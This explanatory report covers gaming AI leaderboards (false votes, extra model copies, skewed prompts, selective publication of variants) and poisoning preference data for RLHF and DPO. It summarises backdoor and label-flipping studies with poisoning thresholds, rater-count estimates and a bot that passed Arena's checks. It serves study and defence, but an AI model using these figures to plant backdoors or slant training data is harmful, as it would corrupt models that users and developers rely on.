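All these changes in rank happened in offline copies of the voting data. Researchers avoided testing them on the live site because false votes would have corrupted a public resource. Their counts therefore cover only votes that a platform accepts and keeps, and most of the researchers assume that the platform does little to stop false votes. The simulation in *Exploring and Mitigating* leaves out bot protection that Arena already had. Zhao and colleagues assumed minimal quality control, and Fleisig and colleagues assumed for their main results that the attacker can identify the models. Cho and Kim warn that their counts are relative evidence of risk, not estimates of what it would take to attack a real platform.

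Defences could make manipulation slightly or much harder, and a count of votes doesn't show which. If Arena discarded half of a group's votes at random, the group would need twice as many. If it linked the group's accounts and discarded everything they had submitted, more votes from those accounts would achieve nothing.

Other assumptions may make manipulation look harder than it is. Assuming that all models are drawn equally often overstates the number of battles needed to manipulate the ranking of a model that Arena shows more often, and attackers could use a more efficient strategy than voting only for the target. A company promoting its own model would also recognise that model's answers more easily than an outsider would.

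Among these studies, only Zhao and colleagues tested automated voting on the live Arena site, in 100 battles in October 2024. Their program got past the bot checks and voted in every battle, always choosing a tie to avoid distorting the ranking. The test does not show whether Arena kept these votes in its final count, or whether it would have stopped a program before it opened the 45,000 battles needed to move a model from second place to first.

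## Changing a ranking without casting a false vote

A group can also change a leaderboard when every vote is sincere. It can enter extra models, choose prompts that suit the model it favours, or test many versions of a model and publish only the best. Checks for false votes would not detect these tactics.

### Why a rank depends on the other candidates

Extra models and skewed prompts can change a ranking because Bradley–Terry scores rank models in nearly the same way as the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every candidate below it on each voter's ballot. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines the same quantity as the average chance that people prefer an option to the others. It proves that Bradley–Terry scores put the options in Borda order when people with different tastes compare every pair equally often. The paper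 is about reward models, but the proof also applies to leaderboards.

This is because fitted scores make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A model with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every shared opponent, so if all pairs meet equally often, it has more predicted wins and therefore more actual ones. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the result may fail if some pairs meet more often than others. Arena pairs models unevenly but reweights votes to compensate, so the result should hold approximately.

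Suppose 52 of 100 voters prefer model A to model B. Someone then adds model C. Those 52 voters rank it between A and B, and the other 48 rank it last.

| | A's points | B's points | C's points | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | 52 | 48 | – | 4 |
| With C | 152 | 96 | 52 | 56 |

Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but A's lead has grown from 4 percent of the largest possible lead to 28 percent. Adding C can also reverse the order. If 52 voters prefer B, then B leads by 52 to 48 without C, but A wins by 148 to 104 with C included. B would still beat both A and C in direct votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of the Borda count, under which a candidate that beats every other one head to head can still lose.

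C helps A in this example only because the votes do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. A and B are almost equal, and so are B and C, so the formula would predict a close result between A and C, but A beats C every time. If voters' choices followed the formula exactly, adding C would not change the gap between A and B, apart from chance. Real choices depart from the formula because voters have different tastes and AI models have different strengths.

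### Entering extra models

A company can gain from extra entries even when choices follow the formula, because each entry is another chance to score too high by luck. At 1,000 votes, where the standard error is about 11 points, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of five about 13. At 20,000 votes, those figures fall to about 1.4 and 3.

Hays and colleagues study companies that want to top one or more leaderboards and can choose how many copies of each model to enter. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 percent chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead, it has five of the 14 entries and a 36 percent chance. On Polymarket, a bet on that company would pay out if any of its copies came first.

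An extra copy also brings new battles, which can raise or lower the company's other scores. Hays and colleagues proved that the extra chance outweighs this side effect if there are enough models and votes, the model has a real chance of leading a leaderboard that matters to the company, and the company isn't already sure to win. More votes reduce the side effect, which is why the proof needs many of them, but they also reduce the role of luck, so fewer models have a real chance of overtaking a better one.

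To estimate the gains, the researchers treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true ones, simulated votes from them, and added between one and five copies of each model in turn. Adding a single copy raised some models about eight places on the Expert, Multi-turn and Coding leaderboards, where each pair of models had been compared fewer than 30 times on average. Gains on the main text leaderboard were much smaller. The best models gained almost nothing, partly because they had few places to climb.

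Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, in which each company lists its own models from best to worst. If a model scores higher than one listed ahead of it, the platform lowers the higher score to match. Suppose a company enters two copies of a model and lists copy 1 first. If copy 1 scores 1,500 and copy 2 scores 1,510, the platform cuts copy 2 to 1,500. If copy 1 scores 1,510 and copy 2 scores 1,500, the platform changes neither score. The company's best score is always copy 1's, so entering copy 2 gives the company no extra chance at a lucky high score. The platform also never has to work out which models are copies.

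In the simulations, this reduced the average gain from copying to about zero, although some models still rose by up to two places. It also made the rankings more accurate, even when companies put some of their own models in the wrong order.

The remedy has weaknesses. A company might list its models in the wrong order so that an unluckily low score for its best closed model doesn't pull down an open-weight model that could lead its own category. Applying the rule separately within each leaderboard would remove that incentive. A harder problem is that a company could enter copies one after another, listing each new one above the failures, until one did well. The rule also caps only a company's own scores, so it would not stop someone from entering copies of an unrelated model to hurt a rival.

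Fleisig and colleagues tested that last possibility, which they call strategic nomination. For each of the 55 models in their data, they looked for the model whose copies would help it most, added up to ten copies with the same results as the original, and recalculated the scores. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th. Most gains were between one and seven places.

These figures may be too high. The data contained about 67 votes per pair of models, so a win rate between two models could easily be off by six percentage points. Copying a model's battles ten times also copies its lucky and unlucky results, while a real copy would receive new votes. Choosing the most helpful of 54 candidates inflates the figures further, because some will look helpful by chance.

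Fleisig and colleagues ran a second test without the copying, in which they removed existing families of models and checked whether the remaining models changed order. Removing a single family could move another model by up to four places. Some of that movement came from having fewer votes, but for 38 percent of models, adding or removing one other model had a larger effect than removing the same number of random battles. The choice of entrants therefore seems to affect a ranking by a few places even when nobody is trying to manipulate it.

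The simplest defence is to limit how many similar models can enter at once. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* accepts only developers' own foundation models that are generally available to the public, which should keep out ten copies of someone else's model. Limiting a company's own models is harder because companies have ordinary reasons to enter several versions. In July 2026, Arena added Claude Opus 5 to the text leaderboard as two entries, "high" and "max".

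### Giving lower places less weight

Another defence is to change the scoring rule. Under the harmonic version of the Borda count, also called the Dowdall rule, a voter's first choice gets one point, the second gets half a point, the third gets a third of a point, and so on. Extra candidates then matter less, because the gaps between low places are small.

Suppose 70 of 100 voters prefer B to A, and someone adds copies of C. The 30 who prefer A rank the copies between A and B, and the 70 who prefer B rank them last. Under the ordinary Borda count, two copies are enough to put A ahead, 230 points to 210. Under the harmonic rule, A gets 65 points and B always gets more than 70, however many copies anyone adds. But if fewer than two-thirds of the voters preferred B, enough copies would put A ahead even under the harmonic rule.

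Arena's voters never rank all the models, so Fleisig and colleagues adapted the rule. They ranked the models by head-to-head results and gave less weight to wins by lower-ranked models. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much of the harmonic weighting applies. At 0.75, a win by the tenth-ranked model counts about a third as much as a win by the top one. The table gives the gains from strategic nomination at each setting. In the last column, a value of 1 means the order is the same as in the ordinary ranking.

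| Setting | Largest gain, in places | Mean of each model's best gain | Agreement with ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 15 | 2.74 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 (fully harmonic) | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a setting of 0.75, which cuts the largest jump from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the mean jump. Harmonic weighting limits extreme jumps but doesn't prevent small ones, which are enough to change which model ranks first. Its drawback is that it also reorders models when nobody is manipulating the ranking, swapping about 40 of the 1,485 pairs at 0.75. A setting of 0.50 would swap only about half as many and still cut the largest jump to 10. The researchers did not test whether the new weights would also protect against false votes or skewed prompts.

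Elections in two Pacific island countries offer some evidence. Kiribati uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections, and Nauru uses the harmonic version. Fleisig and colleagues cite the political scientist Benjamin Reilly, who documented effective strategic voting and nomination in Kiribati. Reilly, and later Jon Fraenkel and Bernard Grofman, found that people tried the same strategies in Nauru with far less success. This fits the theory, but the two countries differ in more than their voting rules. Voters in both countries also rank the candidates on a ballot, so the evidence supports the harmonic rule itself more than the version adapted for leaderboards.

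### Choosing the prompts

On an open leaderboard, voters also choose the prompts. A group that wants to promote a model can ask about whatever that model does best and then vote honestly. The group's members do not need to recognise the model, because honest votes on those prompts will favour it on average.

Suppose a model wins 70 percent of its battles in Hungarian and half of those in other languages. If Hungarian prompts make up 1 percent of the total, its overall win rate is 50.2 percent. If a group adds enough Hungarian battles to raise that share to 10 percent, the win rate rises to 52 percent, a gain of about 12 Elo points.

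Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by finding the language in which each model ranked highest and adding copies of real battles in that language, up to about 10 percent of the dataset. The largest gain was 15 places, with one model rising from 33rd to 18th after Hungarian battles were added and another from 38th to 23rd after Croatian ones were. Adding as few as 500 prompts changed some ranks. When the researchers sorted prompts by features such as creativity or mathematics instead of language, the largest gain was 14 places, so a filter for unusual languages would not be a complete defence. Combining skewed prompts with added models raised one model by 45 places.

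Chance may also have inflated these gains. The researchers accepted any language with at least 20 battles, and a model can easily look strong in 20 battles through luck. In their regression, models tended to gain more when their best language had fewer battles. Models may really differ more in rare languages, but the same pattern would appear if copying the battles had multiplied lucky results, which new votes from a real group would not repeat.

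Skewed prompts are also inefficient on a large leaderboard. The group cannot choose which models appear, so most of its votes are cast in battles without its favourite. The equivalent of 500 prompts in 100,000 would be about 46,000 prompts on Arena's text leaderboard. This method, too, is therefore a more realistic threat to small leaderboards.

An undistorted mix of prompts is also hard to define. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the share of Russian prompts on Arena rose from 1 percent in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024. That shift is larger than the one in the Hungarian example, and it may simply reflect new users. Arena's own decisions also change the mix. In May 2026 it added votes from one-model chats, which it said brought longer and harder prompts and more coding.

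Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight. Extra Hungarian prompts would then make a model's Hungarian result more precise without making Hungarian count for more in the overall score. But this gives small groups a lot of influence. Their data contained about 40 languages and 100,000 votes, so each language would carry the weight of 2,500 average votes. In a language with only 20 votes, each would count 125 times as much as an average vote, so a few false ones could do great damage.

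An operator could reduce that risk by merging small groups, or by giving each group a fixed weight based on how people normally use chatbots. Either choice requires judging which uses matter. Fleisig and colleagues also outline a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which similar prompts and answers have diminishing influence. It would not need fixed groups, but they present it only as theory, and it could require a lot of computation.

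### Testing many versions and publishing one

A company can also use private tests to find the version of a model that voters like best. Singh and colleagues examined records of about two million Arena battles and found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release in April 2025. Google had ten between January and March. Companies did not have to publish the scores of the variants they rejected.

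Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and they used two of its models to test the effect. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A company that published only the higher score would have gained several places each time.

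Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a company that can choose the luckier result benefits from that noise.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It also said the simulation mixed up luck, which fades as new votes come in, with finding a version that voters really prefer, which Arena considers part of a benchmark's job.

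Arena estimated that picking the best of 50 variants, with 3,000 votes each, would gain about 11 points from luck alone. That is plausible, because the standard error at 3,000 votes is about 6.4 points and the best of 50 equally good variants should beat the average by about 2.2 standard errors, or 14 points. A gain of 100 points from luck is not plausible. Still, 11 points would have moved a model several places within the top fifteen of Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026.

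How long the advantage lasts depends on whether the test votes stay in the score. In its reply, Arena promised to label a model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. It introduced a "preliminary" label in September 2025. If the 3,000 test votes still counted, 2,000 new votes would reduce an 11-point advantage only to about 7 points, and another 25,000 would reduce it to about 1. Hays and colleagues point out that a platform can remove the advantage by basing the public score only on votes cast after release.

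Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a company can test privately at once, for example to three. Under its current policy, Arena does neither. Companies may test several variants, subject to capacity, and may withdraw one before its rating stabilises.

Arena denied favouritism, saying its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to any company. It had tested nine such models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But Arena also promised to state explicitly that every company could test multiple variants, which suggests the earlier wording had been unclear. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* later included that statement.

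Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of a day's battles, while the highest daily figure for the startup Reka was 3.3 percent. Arena said it showed the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve the experience for users. The extra battles still give a company more prompts to learn from.

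To measure the value of those prompts, the researchers trained three versions of a small model on different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Arena objected that the comparison used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of Arena's voters. The experiment therefore suggests that Arena data helps a model do well on Arena, but it doesn't show how many points the data would add to a model's Arena score.

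One dispute was mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues estimated that open models accounted for 8.8 percent of the data. Arena criticised this estimate and put the figure at 40.9 percent. The estimate had left out models such as Llama, whose weights are public but which Singh and colleagues do not count as fully open source. They now report 8.9 percent for fully open models and 29.7 percent for open-weight ones, which together come close to Arena's figure.

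The researchers also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena listed only 47 as retired. Retiring a model can distort the ranking if the prompts later change, because its results reflect only the earlier prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the ranking. Arena has kept a public list of retired models since June 2025, but the list does not correct the scores.

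### Meta's Llama 4 variant

In April 2025, Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on LMArena's leaderboard, where it reached second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had released a different version to the public. After users complained, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, and that the released version did much worse when it entered the leaderboard.

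LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules had not specifically banned customised versions. Meta had labelled the model experimental but had not told readers that the freely available model might perform differently. Meta said that it experimented with many variants and that the experimental one was optimised for chat.

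The votes could all have been honest, and the ranking may have correctly measured how much voters liked the experimental model. The distortion came from readers applying that result to a different model.

Arena's current policy requires a company that wants a score published before a model's full release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Under this rule, a company could still tune the model it releases to voters' tastes, but the public would at least get the model that earned the score.

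## How slanted comparisons pass into a trained model

A false vote on a leaderboard changes a score directly, but a false label in training data acts through several steps. It is first added to a dataset of many thousands of comparisons. It then shifts the reward model or, under DPO, the chatbot itself, which can change the answers that users read. The label's effect may weaken at any of these steps, and it may grow at some of them.

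### What flipped labels do to a preference

Suppose honest raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and someone flips a fraction e of the labels at random. A label now favours A if it did so from the start and nobody flipped it, or if it favoured B and somebody did. The share of labels for A is therefore

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

The reward model gives the two answers scores that differ by d, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns that gap into a predicted probability, σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Training minimises the logistic loss, which for this pair is

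−q·ln σ(d) − (1 − q)·ln σ(−d)

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability σ(d) equals q. The reward model therefore learns the preference in the labels, including the flipped ones, and the learned gap is d = ln(q/(1 − q)).

If p is 70 percent and e is 10 percent, q is 66 percent and the gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66. Rearranging the formula for q gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½), so flipping 10 percent of labels always moves the preference a fifth of the way to an even split. The preference reverses only if someone flips more than half the labels.

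As on a leaderboard, a coordinated group does more damage than careless raters because its members always mark B as the winner. If the other raters choose A with probability p and the group supplies a fraction c of the labels, A's share falls to p(1 − c), which is below one half once c exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). The group needs about 29 percent of the labels to reverse a 70 percent preference for A, but only about 9 percent to reverse a 55 percent preference.

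The group can also concentrate on one subject. Suppose 1 percent of a dataset concerns a particular company, honest raters split 70 to 30 on every pair, and the group supplies 40 percent of the labels about that company, always voting against the honest majority. On that subject, the learned probability that the majority's answer is better falls to 42 percent, and the gap between the two answers' scores goes from 0.85 to −0.32, so the reward model now scores the wrong answers higher. The group has supplied only 0.4 percent of the dataset, and the reward model's accuracy against honest labels on all subjects falls only from 70 to 69.6 percent, which would be easy to miss. Flipping the same number of labels at random across the dataset would shrink the gap by less than 1 percent and would not change which answers score higher.

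This arithmetic treats each subject separately. In a real reward model, a slant may spread to related questions, or honest labels on those questions may weaken it.

DPO uses the same loss, with β(m₁ − m₂) in place of d, so false labels directly change the chatbot's probabilities. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), it is hard to predict how flipping a single label will affect the finished model, so an attacker has difficulty choosing the most useful labels to flip.

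### Damage that accuracy does not reveal

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested random flips on two real reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Both were trained on Anthropic's public preference data with between 0 and 50 percent of the labels flipped. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved at 16 percent flipped labels for the smaller model and at 33 percent for the larger. The formula above predicts halving at 19 percent for pairs with a 90 percent preference and at nearly 25 percent for close ones, so one result is below the predicted range and the other is above it.

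Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10 percent corruption. A small drop is expected from the formula, since random flips shrink the gap between scores without changing its sign, and accuracy depends only on the sign. A developer who checks accuracy alone could therefore miss a large loss of signal.

When Wu flipped the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the widest gaps, most of the signal remained, but almost none remained when he flipped the 30 percent with the narrowest gaps. False labels on close pairs can therefore do the most damage, and they are also the hardest to detect.

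To see whether this would reach users, he had a chatbot write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the corrupted reward models to pick the best. With half the labels flipped, the chosen answers were no better than ones picked at random. But the corrupted model's scores kept rising as it was given more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

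If someone alters the labels after the raters have finished, the raters may not notice either. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it, and they missed 91 percent of these swaps. Errors can also persist in published data. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that went undiscovered for months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

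### Why the chatbot is harder to corrupt than the reward model

Much of the early work on poisoning, which means placing false or slanted examples in training data, concerns backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a prompt contains a trigger. In the terms used above, a trigger is a subject that the attacker has invented. Honest raters never label prompts that contain it, so the attacker supplies all the labels for those prompts and c is 100 percent.

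*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a rater who marks harmful answers as better whenever a trigger is present. The experiments used about 42,500 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the reward model's accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter version. An accuracy below 50 percent means that the reward model scores the harmful answer higher more often than not.

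| Labels poisoned | Accuracy, ordinary prompts | Accuracy, prompts with trigger | Backdoor in the finished chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | no |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | – |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | no |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | only with longer or narrower training |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | no |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | yes, stronger |

About 212 false labels were enough to corrupt the reward model, but corrupting the chatbot took ten times as many. With 3 percent of the labels false, the backdoor persisted in the chatbot only if the researchers ran reinforcement learning for twice as long or confined the false labels to one harmful topic. In the second case, the backdoor worked mainly on that topic. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed the same in all of these tests.

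One reason for the gap is that the attacker loses control after the reward model is trained. In the next stage the chatbot writes its own answers, and the reward model can reinforce only those. If the chatbot almost never writes a harmful answer, a reward model that would score one highly has few chances to reinforce it. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates false labels because honest raters already disagree so much.

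*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence for the first explanation. The researchers tried to make a chatbot mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably without a trigger. They added 3,500 planted pairs to 349,000 comparisons drawn from Reddit votes (1 percent), and 2,000 planted pairs to 44,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons (4.6 percent). On average across the targets, the poisoned reward models scored a planted answer above the original preferred one 80 to 95 percent of the time. Their accuracy on clean pairs did not change.

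They then trained an 11-billion-parameter model in three rounds. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers per prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the model trained on the picks. They counted the attack as successful if the mentions it aimed for kept increasing and reached at least 10 percent of answers. It succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset. In ten of the twelve cases aiming for favourable mentions, nearly every answer ended up praising the target. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce.

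The attack's success depended on how often the model mentioned the target before the reward model began choosing. The attack worked in every case where the model had mentioned the target in the right tone more than 5.3 percent of the time. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a target that a clean chatbot already mentions that often. The figure is a rough guide because it comes from 24 related cases, but it suggests that preference training mostly amplifies what a model already writes.

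The planted pairs contained answers that another AI model had written on request, and the chatbot also trained directly on those answers. A rater usually has less power than this. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is a malicious annotator who can change labels but not the prompts or answers.

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack that only flips labels. The attack was meant to make a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model write longer answers, which would cost customers more where providers charge by length. The training data was a public set of about 330,000 safety comparisons.

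| Labels flipped | Mean answer length, in tokens | Longer than the clean model's answer | Reward model's accuracy on safety | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | – | 69.9% | 7.4% |
| 5%, random among those that favoured a shorter answer | 73.5 | 57.1% | 69.9% | 13.7% |
| 5%, selected for effect | 85.6 | 73.1% | 69.0% | 9.9% |

With 5 percent of the comparisons flipped, the slant reached the finished chatbot even without a trigger. But length is easy to influence, because a chatbot already writes answers of many lengths for the reward model to score. Choosing which comparisons to flip also required access to the whole dataset and a clean reward model to check them against. An insider at the developer might have both, but an ordinary rater's result would be closer to the one in the middle row.

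Fu, Sharma and colleagues tested 22 models in *PoisonBench* (2024) and found that the effect of poisoned preference data grew log-linearly with the poisoned share, which suggests a gradual increase with no sharp threshold. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Other studies don't settle whether size helps either. Wu's larger reward model tolerated more random flips, but Rando and Tramèr's 7- and 13-billion-parameter models both succumbed when 5 percent of the data was poisoned. All of these models are small by current standards, so the percentages may not carry over to a leading chatbot.

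### DPO and the difference between preferring and writing

*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) reports that false labels on 0.5 percent of the data were enough to plant a backdoor through DPO that a trigger in the prompt would activate. Producing harmful behaviour without a trigger took false labels on 25 percent of the data, even when the researchers chose the most influential examples. The second figure is closer to what a group of slanted raters would need, because their labels would have to outweigh honest ones on the same kinds of prompt.

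Even under DPO, a model can learn a false preference and still rarely produce the preferred answer, because the formula compares two answers with each other and does not require either to be likely. Suppose training raises the probability of a planted answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and makes the alternative a hundred times less likely. The pair counts as learned because the model favours the planted answer over the alternative far more strongly than it did before training, but it will still write that answer only once in ten thousand tries.

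Training on example answers doesn't have this limit, because it raises the probability of the planted answer directly. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, trained small Qwen and Gemma models this way after poisoning 2 to 10 percent of the source examples. On new prompts containing the trigger, the models showed the planted behaviour 82 to 100 percent of the time.

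### Poison at more than one stage

Before developers train a chatbot on preferences, they usually train it to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned this stage, the preference stage, or both, using one Llama and three Qwen models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The attack was again a backdoor that produced harmful answers. The table gives results for the smallest model when the preference stage used DPO.

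| Example answers poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| none | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Clean DPO training suppressed a backdoor planted in the example answers, but a small amount of poisoned preference data restored it. The percentages in the first column are shares of only the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, so 0.5 percent is about 23 examples. If the preference dataset had the 42,500 pairs that Rando and Tramèr used, the successful attack on both the example answers and the preference data used roughly 450 poisoned items in all, and the less successful attack on DPO alone used about 640 pairs.

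Reinforcement learning with a reward model was more resistant. Poisoning 5 percent of the preference labels had almost no effect on its own, and clean preference training suppressed, but did not erase, the backdoor planted by the example answers. When Sanderson and colleagues combined the two attacks, the backdoor worked again in the larger models, though the 1.7-billion-parameter model appeared to resist it. A developer who tests each stage separately might therefore wrongly conclude that both stages are safe.

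This result also casts doubt on the earlier 5 percent threshold, because Rando and Tramèr also used the poisoned data in the fine-tuning stage in their main experiments. They state that the attack also works when that stage is clean, but the 2026 result suggests the extra poison helped. Raters who supply only comparisons may therefore need more than 5 percent of the labels to plant a backdoor through a reward model. A contractor that supplies both example answers and comparisons might need less.

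### What one user's clicks can teach

Users who click feedback buttons control the prompt and the rating, but not the answer. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a single user who gets a chatbot to write a false statement some of the time and gives a thumbs up whenever it does. They mixed 200 such ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them, mostly with KTO, a method that learns from ratings of single answers instead of pairs.

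| What the clicks promoted | Wanted answer when the model chose between two | Wanted answer in free writing |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | from 5% to between 51% and 65% | no effect |
| False financial news | from 34% to 80.7% | no effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

General ability, measured with a standard knowledge test, hardly changed. The large effects on invented facts appeared only when the model had to choose between two statements, which is not how people normally use a chatbot. In free writing, the model mostly reverted to its earlier answers, and only 16 percent of its responses contained the planted claims even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were false. With DPO instead of KTO, the figures for the invented animal were 11 percent in forced choices and 5 percent in free writing.

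Insecure code is the more worrying case because the effect carried over to ordinary requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model do more of something it already does is easier than teaching it a new fact, which fits the finding on company mentions in *Best-of-Venom*. The greater risk from feedback buttons may therefore be a shift among the model's existing behaviours, such as which library or product it recommends.

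In these experiments one user supplied 10 percent of all feedback, which is impossible on a product with millions of users. It therefore matters a great deal whether the effect depends on the share of false ratings or on their number. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 false ratings about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false statement 73 percent of the time, and they concluded that the number matters more. Rando and Tramèr concluded the opposite, because training longer on data that was 3 percent poisoned had less effect than raising the share to 5 percent.

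The label arithmetic can partly reconcile the two. Adding ordinary ratings on other subjects dilutes false ratings about the stock market but doesn't contradict them. The group's influence should therefore depend on its share of the ratings on the subject it targets, and on whether there are enough examples for the model to learn from. If so, a growing user base protects a popular subject, where honest users rate the same kind of answer, but does little for an obscure one.

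Diluting poisoned examples with clean ones can even help an attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) is about fine-tuning on example answers instead of preferences, but it shows that a simple conversion from shares to numbers can be unreliable. When the researchers trained a Gemma model on 50,000 poisoned examples alone, the planted habit appeared in at most 30 percent of answers in each of four runs. In one run with 2,500 poisoned examples and 97,500 clean ones, it appeared in 92 percent.

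A group's share of the clicks also depends on how many other people click. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 76 percent had used the thumbs buttons, 63 percent had compared ChatGPT's second attempt at an answer with its first, and 29 percent had written comments. Just over half of those who used the thumbs buttons did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. The researchers sought out people who had given feedback, partly through AI forums, so these rates don't represent all users.

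The survey is more useful for what it suggests about who gives feedback. More than three-quarters of respondents were aged 18 to 34, 63 percent were men, and 41 percent had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. Daily users were more likely to use the thumbs buttons. The way respondents were recruited exaggerates some of these patterns, but if a small, active part of the user base supplies most of the feedback, a coordinated group competes only with those users.

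Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has 10 million weekly users and one in 200 of them rates one answer a week, which produces 50,000 ratings. Fifty accounts that each rate 50 answers would add 2,500, or almost 5 percent of the new total, though they make up 0.0005 percent of users. If all 2,500 were on a subject that gets only 1,000 honest ratings a week, they would make up more than 70 percent of the ratings on that subject. These shares assume that the company uses every rating and does not notice the pattern. Hillel and colleagues worked with open models and could not test the safeguards of commercial ones.

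### From shares of data to numbers of raters

Paid raters don't have to compete with millions of users. To convert a share of the labels into a number of people, suppose a developer has a million comparisons, each labelled once, and 2,000 raters who label 500 each. These figures are also invented, since developers rarely publish the real ones.

| Share of false labels | Labels | Raters, if all their labels are false | Raters, if one label in five is false |
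|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, which corrupted a reward model | 5,000 | 10 | 50 |
| 5%, which put a backdoor into a chatbot | 50,000 | 100 | 500 |
| 25%, which DPO required without a trigger | 250,000 | 500 | more than the whole pool |

A rater who falsified every label would stand out, so the last column is more realistic for a group that wants to stay hidden. To make a given share of all labels false, the group's share of the pool has to equal that share divided by the fraction of its own labels that it falsifies. The size of the dataset doesn't matter as long as the effect depends on the share of labels that are false, not the number.

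Smaller pools of raters are much more exposed to distortion. The 143 people who worked on Anthropic's 2022 dataset supplied an average of about 2,370 conversations each. If each conversation produced one label, seven average raters would account for 5 percent of the dataset. For the harmlessness comparisons in the backdoor experiments, 5 percent is about 2,100 labels, fewer than one average rater supplied. Each of those pairs had one annotator, so no other annotator could have outvoted a false label.

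Whether a group can slant the model on one subject depends mainly on who chooses the prompts. Suppose 1 percent of the million comparisons concern the subject, and honest raters split 70 to 30. To reverse the preference, the group would have to supply 29 percent of those 10,000 labels, or about 2,900. Six raters could do this if they could choose what to work on. If the developer assigns pairs at random, each rater sees only about five on the subject, and the group would need about 570 members, or 29 percent of the pool.

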